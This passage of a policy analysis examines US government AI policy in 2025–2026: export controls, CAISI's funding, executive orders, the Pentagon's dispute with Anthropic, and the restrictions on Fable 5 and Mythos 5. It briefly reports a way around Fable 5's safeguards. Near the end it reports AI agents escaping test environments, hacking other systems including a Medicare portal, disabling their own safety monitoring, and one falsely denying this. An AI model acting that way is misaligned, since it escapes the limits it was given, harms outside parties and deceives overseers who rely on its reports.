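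The White House was willing to make some safety measures compulsory. Under its plan, research institutions that take federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and officials would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". AI labs could sell models to the government only if those models were "free from top-down ideological bias". The administration could have used the same purchasing rules to make labs submit models for safety testing, probably without a new statute, but the plan includes no such condition. Lack of legal authority therefore does not explain the omission very well.

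### Land, power, customers and capital

Data centres need land, electricity and permits. Under the plan, federal agencies would exempt many data centres from full environmental review, speed up permits and offer federal land for data centres and the power stations that supply them. In an order signed the same day, Trump directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large projects. This support could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

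Trump also created a programme that month to help find foreign customers for American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models and software, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help them close deals with foreign buyers. The Commerce Department has separately allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. In its announcement, the department cited "continued American AI dominance" as a benefit.

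In August 2025 the government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, taking about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. It paid mostly with grant money that Congress had already approved. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, which looks more like support for the industry than an attempt to control it.

Government stakes in the labs themselves, which Trump and Altman both raised in the summer of 2026, would create a conflict of interest similar to that of the offshore drilling agency, which collected royalties from the rigs it inspected. Suppose the public held 5% of a lab worth $800 billion. If officials delayed a model and the lab's value fell by a tenth, people would see a $4 billion loss on paper but not the harm the delay prevented, which might be much larger.

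Chen argues that help with data centres, new export markets and shareholdings amount to an emerging industrial policy that sustains investment in AI. That investment in turn supports the technology, fossil fuel, property and asset management industries. This would give a president a reason to protect the AI boom even if he had no interest in AI itself. However, Chen's argument is about who benefits, and many policies benefit people whom officials did not have in mind.

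Democrats pursued growth as well. An AI Now Institute essay on policy from 2019 to 2023 examines plans for publicly funded computing power for researchers and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. Biden's officials had promised an industrial policy that put workers and small businesses ahead of national champions. The institute argues that in AI they kept spending public money in markets dominated by a few companies, assuming that more AI is good for the public. But the same administration also required labs to report on their models. A government can promote an industry and still want to know how dangerous its products are, so subsidies alone are poor evidence that it treats danger as secondary.

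### Selling chips to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. The Action Plan calls keeping advanced computing power from adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". In April, officials had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. But nine days before the plan's release, Nvidia announced that the same administration would let it resume those sales.

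In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China. That December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share.

The revenue share is evidence against danger as the main reason for these controls, if we judge an action by how it ended. Nothing had made the chips safer, and a chip can train the same models whether or not the Treasury gets a quarter of the price. Nvidia had lobbied hard, the US was negotiating with China over trade, and the government got money.

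Officials gave a security-related reason for allowing the sales. If Chinese developers can buy good American chips, they have less reason to switch to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. This is a valid reason, but it concerns market share and control. It would also justify allowing the sales without the government taking a share of the revenue.

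Policy has since tightened on remote access to chips. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them train models without importing the chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule reduces American chipmakers' sales, so growth cannot fully explain chip policy. But it holds back foreign rather than American labs and gives officials another permission to grant or refuse, so it fits the middle form of the claim.

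### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to develop tests for advanced models. It was part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and had no regulatory power. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

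Much of the testing continued after the name change. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with labs and evaluates their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Misalignment is not on that list, although the Action Plan later gave CAISI a role in research on controlling AI systems.

The centre's other new duties are about competition. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in foreign models. It is also supposed to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

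CAISI tests AI models for dangers and is also told to resist foreign rules that burden American companies, and these duties can conflict. Suppose its testers find that a leading American model gives dangerous help with biology, and a European regulator proposes to restrict the model for that reason. CAISI would have the best evidence for the restriction, but also an instruction to resist rules of that kind. It could argue that this one is necessary, but it would have to persuade the Commerce Department, which promotes exports.

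By late 2026 CAISI was struggling. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In September Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies had not yet made the change. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

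In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A testing body that publishes nothing and answers to the president's staff can no longer embarrass the government with its findings, even if the White House only wanted expert advice quickly. The nuclear and aviation cases suggest that whether a testing body can do so matters more than which department it belongs to.

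### What CAISI has to spend

Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, but no more than $10 million of it for CAISI, the centre that tests dangerous models.

The think tank IFP estimates CAISI's budget at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers.

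| Item | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Money from Congress and half of a two-year loan |
| CAISI, requested | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | The administration's request to Congress |
| Defence contracts with four AI labs | From mid-2025 | Up to $800 million | The most the Pentagon may spend, not what it has spent |
| Federal contracts related to AI | 2022 | About $3.3 billion | AI Now's figure for the whole government |
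| Intel shares | August 2025 | $8.9 billion | An investment that the government could sell |
| Military autonomy, requested | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles |

Drones cost more than tests, so it is fairer to compare CAISI's budget with the cost of the work the government has given it. IFP estimates that doing everything the Action Plan assigns to the centre would cost $84 million a year, and a bare minimum $26 million. In fiscal 2026 CAISI had less than a fifth of the full amount and not much more than half of the minimum. The estimate may be high, because IFP wants a bigger CAISI and includes work on promoting American standards, but even half of the $84 million would be well above CAISI's budget.

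IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. That comparison is less persuasive, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

CAISI's budget is small, but the administration wants to raise it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). The administration then asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, as Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update*. It also proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The exception for CAISI presumably means that officials value its work.

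They may value it for more than one reason. Gates and Szakal list the purposes of the increase as faster AI innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", before testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Members of Congress who wanted more testing made a similar case. Their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) described NIST's work on testing and security as critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". They may believe this, or they may have learned that this is how to get money for safety from this government. Either way, people would ask for money like this if the middle form of the claim were true.

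For both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, the administration requested about $4 billion for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research in computing. Congress had given the foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A government trying to maximise the long-run growth of AI would hardly propose halving the budget that pays to train its researchers, so the policy seems to favour the AI companies that exist now.

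### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the first version of his order on voluntary testing the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

David Sacks, an investor who had until recently been Trump's AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that he passed on fears from some people in the industry that a voluntary system would turn into licensing, slow American development and let China take the lead. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

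Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, reportedly took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other allies had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The revised order gave the commerce secretary a place in the consultations, and it cut the government's preview of a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer", because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. BGR's Sean Cooksey, who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war".

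Shortening the preview from 90 days to 30 answered complaints from industry, as the growth explanation would predict. Nobody claimed in those twelve days to have found that models were less dangerous, or that testers could do in 30 days what had taken 90. The complaints had some merit. Labs had recently released six models in three months, and at that rate a 90-day preview would put six models under review at once, compared with two for a 30-day preview. A lab that took part would also sell its model later than one that did not.

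The argument about China was weaker. A preview delays the sale of a finished model, but the lab can keep training the next one, so even a 90-day delay would have done little to reduce the American lead in research. The harm would have been commercial, through lost revenue and slower adoption, which matter to a government that wants American AI used around the world.

Trump's decision to sign the order is evidence that AI regulation also responds to danger. He could have abandoned it, as Sacks's allies hoped. Instead he accepted a version close to the one he had rejected, because enough people around him thought that doing nothing about models as good at hacking as Mythos was no longer safe, or no longer looked safe.

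### State laws

States have passed their own AI laws, independently of the executive branch in Washington. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, imposes similar duties and gives labs 72 hours to report an incident.

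Neither law slows a lab much, and Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, so the laws do not refute the middle form. But California has more to lose than any other state if the labs leave, and it gained almost no control over them. The most natural explanation for what it did is that it wanted to reduce risk, or to be seen reducing it.

The Trump administration has tried three times to discourage state AI laws. In 2025 it backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have tied federal broadband money to compliance. The Senate removed the ban, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. A few weeks later, the administration used the Action Plan to tell agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws".

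The third attempt was Trump's order of 11 December 2025. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to list the state laws that conflict with federal policy. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would override them. The order also revived the threat to broadband money, which the Senate had voted against five months earlier.

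The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Lathrop GPM told its clients in June 2026 that state AI laws would stay enforceable until a court ruled otherwise or Congress acted, and by early December none of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law. Trump's order evidently did not deter Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

There is a good argument for a single national rule, because a frontier model is sold in every state at once and 50 sets of duties would be hardest on small companies. An administration that cared about danger might therefore want to replace state laws with a stronger federal one. But it would probably not attack the state laws before the federal law was in place, since that risks a period with neither.

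Congress is divided as well. On 2 June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat published a joint draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which opens with rules for frontier AI and a legal basis for CAISI. Later that month the House science committee approved a separate bill by Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anyone describing what "the government" wants in this period has to specify which part of it they mean, because it includes a president who ended reporting duties, a Treasury secretary who wanted models tested, a Senate that protected state laws and two large states that wrote such laws.

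### What officials may have believed

The administration's officials may have held beliefs that made their choices reasonable. The case against the administration rests on the assumption that they saw the danger and gave it little weight.

US officials may have thought the danger was small. In early 2025 AI had caused no disaster, and people who had warned about earlier models looked alarmist. Officials who sincerely held this view would remove burdens on the industry but change course if new evidence appeared, while indifferent officials would not respond to the evidence. What happened in spring 2026 favours the sincere explanation. IFP reports that after Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well models could carry out cyberattacks, the White House hastily formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Still, the agency that protects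 critical infrastructure had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, and the response dealt almost entirely with hacking, the danger that most threatens the state.

Another belief is that China leading in AI would be worse than anything American labs might do. Abiri rejects this argument, which he says holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down appreciably, and speed makes the country safer on balance. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by giving up safeguards would be short-lived. A defender could reply that even a few months' lead would be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development.

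If officials really feared a Chinese lead above all, they would deny China computing power even when doing so cost American companies money. The rule of November 2026 is consistent with that fear. Allowing H200 sales to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue is consistent with it only if one accepts that dependence on American chips will hold China back more than the chips help it.

Finally, officials may have thought that early rules would fail. Biden's reporting requirement is a fair example, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below its threshold. But Biden had told the commerce secretary to update the threshold regularly, so Trump could have had it fixed. Not knowing enough yet is a good reason to hold back on detailed safety rules, but not to stop collecting information.

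Money and staff are the best test here, because someone who is unsure about a danger has a reason to pay to learn more. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and spending $84 million a year on testing would prevent one disaster in ten. The testing would be worth the money if the chance of a disaster were above 0.84% a year. An official who put the chance at 0.1% could honestly refuse to spend that much, but one who said that nobody knew the chance could not easily defend spending only $15 million. The request for $28 million is a step in the right direction.

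Officials' choice of voluntary agreements and light rules does not show what they believed. They would likely have made the same choice if they thought the danger was small, feared China, distrusted early regulation, or did not care about the danger.

The next good evidence may come from the task force that Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027. If it finds serious dangers beyond hacking and the budget for testing them does not change, it will be much harder to believe that officials were merely unconvinced of such dangers.

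## The 2026 US interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to keep out of the AI industry's way, intervened directly against two of America's leading labs. It blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier in March and forced the company to withdraw two models in June. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI agreed. With each step, the government gave up either the use of good software or the goodwill of an industry it wanted to promote, so these actions are good evidence of its priorities.

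### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. At first the Defense Department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it one of its four big contracts with AI labs. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

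In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to other AI companies.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation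 and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The government argues that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

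Anthropic says it never objected to any particular operation and accepts that military decisions belong to the government. It says it refused because its tests showed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and because surveillance law predates what AI can now do with data about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth's two threats make sense if he wanted Claude without limits, but they are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. If he thought Anthropic might poison its software, he would hardly have considered forcing the company to keep supplying it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Of the possible motives, control explains this dispute best. An unreliable supplier can endanger soldiers, but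 it is difficult to describe the department's aim as making AI safer when it was trying to remove limits that Anthropic had set partly on safety grounds.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One law covers military purchases and defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. The other is a 2018 statute on supply chain security.

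On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first law. She wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and struck down the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

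A month later the government won under the 2018 statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not punished Anthropic for supporting regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

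The courts considered different kinds of restriction. The limits in Anthropic's contract were only written terms, and Lin found that the company could not access or switch off a model once the military had installed it. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the installed model keeps that training. A commander could reasonably worry that Claude would refuse a request in battle, even without suspecting anyone of sabotage.

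That worry would justify buying a different model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing in May that the government could do that without giving the company a damaging label. The worry does not explain Hegseth's ban on contractors, which, before Lin struck it down, meant that a firm selling boots to the army had to stop using Claude for its payroll.

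The government's win in Washington is weak evidence of how dangerous Claude was, because the judges mainly decided who may assess the danger. The majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

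On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

While the Defense Department was removing Claude from its systems, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a programme for using it to defend computer systems. On 17 April Amodei met White House staff to discuss cooperation, and around the same time news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department,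 whose lawyers were then arguing in court that Anthropic could not be trusted.

Trump responded to models like Mythos with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June after calling off the signing of a stricter draft. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal computers' defences and set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials would find software flaws and distribute repairs. It gave them 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. Labs could also use the framework to ask whether a model still in development would be covered. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

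Some people who wanted stronger oversight thought the order's main weakness was its disclaimer of licensing. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make that system mandatory.

### The 12 June letter

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says he cited laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers might now need ways to check their users'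 nationality.

The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had added safeguards meant to keep the public from using the model's hacking abilities.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and Anthropic had not done so. Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards, which could open the model's restricted abilities to people Anthropic had not approved. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, possibly within a few weeks. Two days after the letter, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's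 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that rival models could also find. According to Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no lab could make perfect safeguards, so applying this standard to every lab "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It called the order a misunderstanding.

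The two accounts are mostly about different things. Anthropic was describing what the demonstration had shown, while officials were worried about what a better method might unlock. The officials had some reason to worry. If 200 million people use a model and one in a million finds a way through its safeguards, 200 people will get through, no matter how long professional testers tried and failed. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a broad method eventually, and was relying on monitoring to catch whoever used it.

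But this was just as true on the day Fable 5 came out, and it applies to every lab's models. A narrow method that reveals little is weak evidence that someone will soon find a broad one. It can explain why officials became alarmed on 12 June, but it doesn't explain very well why they left other capable models alone.

### How the controls ended

In late June, officials made an exception to the controls that let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, took this as a sign of a new level of government influence over AI. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

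He gave several reasons. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that controlled technology reaches people who should not have it. DW reports that his letter listed Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. He also wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had also added safeguards.

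If the new safeguards closed the weakness, the government lifted the controls for the same reason a safety regulator would have. The timing also fits the aim of the official who had wanted a few weeks to harden federal systems, since the order's 30-day deadline for that work was 2 July, two days after Lutnick lifted the controls. However, Lutnick did not mention federal defences when he lifted them, and officials did not publish a test showing that the safeguards worked. A government would also welcome a promise to cooperate whether it feared hackers or wanted control.

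### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited launch after seeing its plans and the models' capabilities. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026), the company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

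| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | After release | Before release |
| What they used | An order backed by penalties | A request |
| The lab's response | Had not agreed to pause, according to an official; obeyed the order | Agreed |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers at first, then some American cybersecurity firms | A small group known to the government |
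| Length of restriction | 18 days | 12 days |

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the framework in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. In early November officials were still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

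Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests could help attackers and let labs train models to pass them. But disclosing who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a lab can object would not help attackers.

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the analysis for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He imagines a president giving his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. Nobody has reported such a case, but the public might never find out about one under unpublished rules.

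Whether this was "licensing" depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. Just Security had predicted in early June that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. Officials got much the same result as a permit scheme without court review, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge.

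### Four explanations

The table applies the five tests for inferring a government's priorities to the actions of June to August.

| Test | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials learned of a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had not agreed to pause | Cyber danger or control |
| Who was hit and spared | Anthropic was hit first and hardest, OpenAI two weeks later; older rival models stayed available | Mixed |
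| Instrument | A letter without reasons, a request, then an unpublished framework | Control, or improvisation at first |
| Ending | Officials lifted both restrictions within three weeks, Anthropic's after new safeguards and promises | Cyber danger or control |
| Money and staff | Little money for civilian testing; the NSA decides which models are covered | Control or improvisation |

The goal of growth explains very little of these interventions. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, the same argument the administration had always made against regulation. Four other explanations fit better.

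The interventions may have been meant to reduce cyber danger. Mythos's cyber capability was real, and officials had spent two months learning what it could do. Some agencies were already using it. Officials also restricted OpenAI's next model, and they ended the restrictions once they had obtained safeguards or time. This motive doesn't easily explain why the letter applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily. According to Transformer, officials wanted to stop the release for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by doing that. If so, they used export law because it was the most readily available tool.

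Officials asked Anthropic to pause and issued an order when it did not. They asked OpenAI to limit its launch and issued no order because it agreed. A government that wanted control over the companies would act this way, but so would a good safety inspector, who doesn't need to close a factory that has agreed to stop the machine. The inspector would differ by working from a written standard and letting companies appeal. Officials published no standard in June and still had not published one in November.

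The controls may have been meant to punish a critic. Trump had threatened in February to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it was unhelpful. In the first week of June, days before the letter, the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). But Lutnick lifted the controls after only 18 days, while Anthropic was still suing the government and refusing the Pentagon's terms.

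A rough calculation shows that the choice between punishment and cyber danger as explanations depends heavily on how one interprets the restrictions on OpenAI. Suppose the feud leads an observer to start with odds of 2:1 in favour of punishment. The observer thinks the probability that officials would have restricted OpenAI too is 0.2 if they were punishing Anthropic and 0.6 if they feared hacking. The probabilities that they would have lifted the controls so soon are 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The odds become 2 × (0.2/0.6) × (0.3/0.6), or 3:1 in favour of cyber danger. Someone who suspects that officials restricted OpenAI partly to look even-handed might raise the 0.2 to 0.5. The odds would then be only 6:5 in favour of cyber danger, which is too close to even to support much of a conclusion.

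The calculation covers only the June letter. The evidence of punishment is much stronger for the Pentagon's designation. One federal judge has found that punishment proven, though two appeals judges rejected the same charge against the parallel designation.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, hired none of the necessary experts and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS. Such improvisation explains why Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and why officials spoke at different times of hardening federal systems, Anthropic's recklessness, diversion and American interests.

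Improvisation describes how officials acted, not what they wanted, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations. It makes the lack of published criteria in June much less suspicious, because the framework was not due for another seven weeks. It was a weaker excuse by November, when officials had a finished framework and had chosen to keep it secret.

Most likely, the June actions began with a real fear of hacking and gave officials a power over releases, which the officials then preferred to leave undefined. This account fits the middle form of the claim but is poor evidence for the strong form, since a government that ignored danger would have had little reason to interrupt its own industry's best products.

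### When the labs' own agents broke into other systems

Lutnick's letter was about harm that users might do, but AI agents at both labs also caused harm that year. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

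In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Australia's government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

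These incidents look at least as serious as the weakness in Fable 5. No victim of that weakness has come to light, whereas an agent did enter a foreign government's system. Yet by early December no federal order to withdraw a model over the incidents had become public, while the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both labs. At least publicly, the US government treated similar dangers differently, acting quickly against possible misuse by hackers but doing much less about misalignment that had already happened. The June order has the same gap because its test covers only cyber capabilities.

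There are innocent explanations. Officials may have learned of the incidents months later, after the labs had fixed the faults. Taking a product off the market doesn't stop an agent from escaping from a test inside the lab. Trump had told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers, but US computer crime law mostly requires intent, which a lab usually lacks when it loses control of its own agent.

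The comparison between the two labs is more favourable to the government. Officials could have used Anthropic's incidents as a respectable excuse for new action against the company, but they do not appear to have done so. This counts against the idea that punishing Anthropic was still driving policy after the summer.

This is all tentative because most of the relevant facts are private. Outsiders don't know what the labs told federal officials, when they told them, or whether the secret framework covers agents. A quiet request to change a model could have left no public trace. OpenAI may have published 19 cases because its agents misbehave more than Anthropic's, or only because it discloses more. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. Congress has not passed a general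 equivalent of California's reporting duty.

### Criteria, a statute and a court

Most critics of the June letter, including Anthropic, want the government to have some power to intervene. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", and would let a president restrict a model temporarily. It would require disclosure and a right to challenge the restriction in court, and might also let Congress overrule it.

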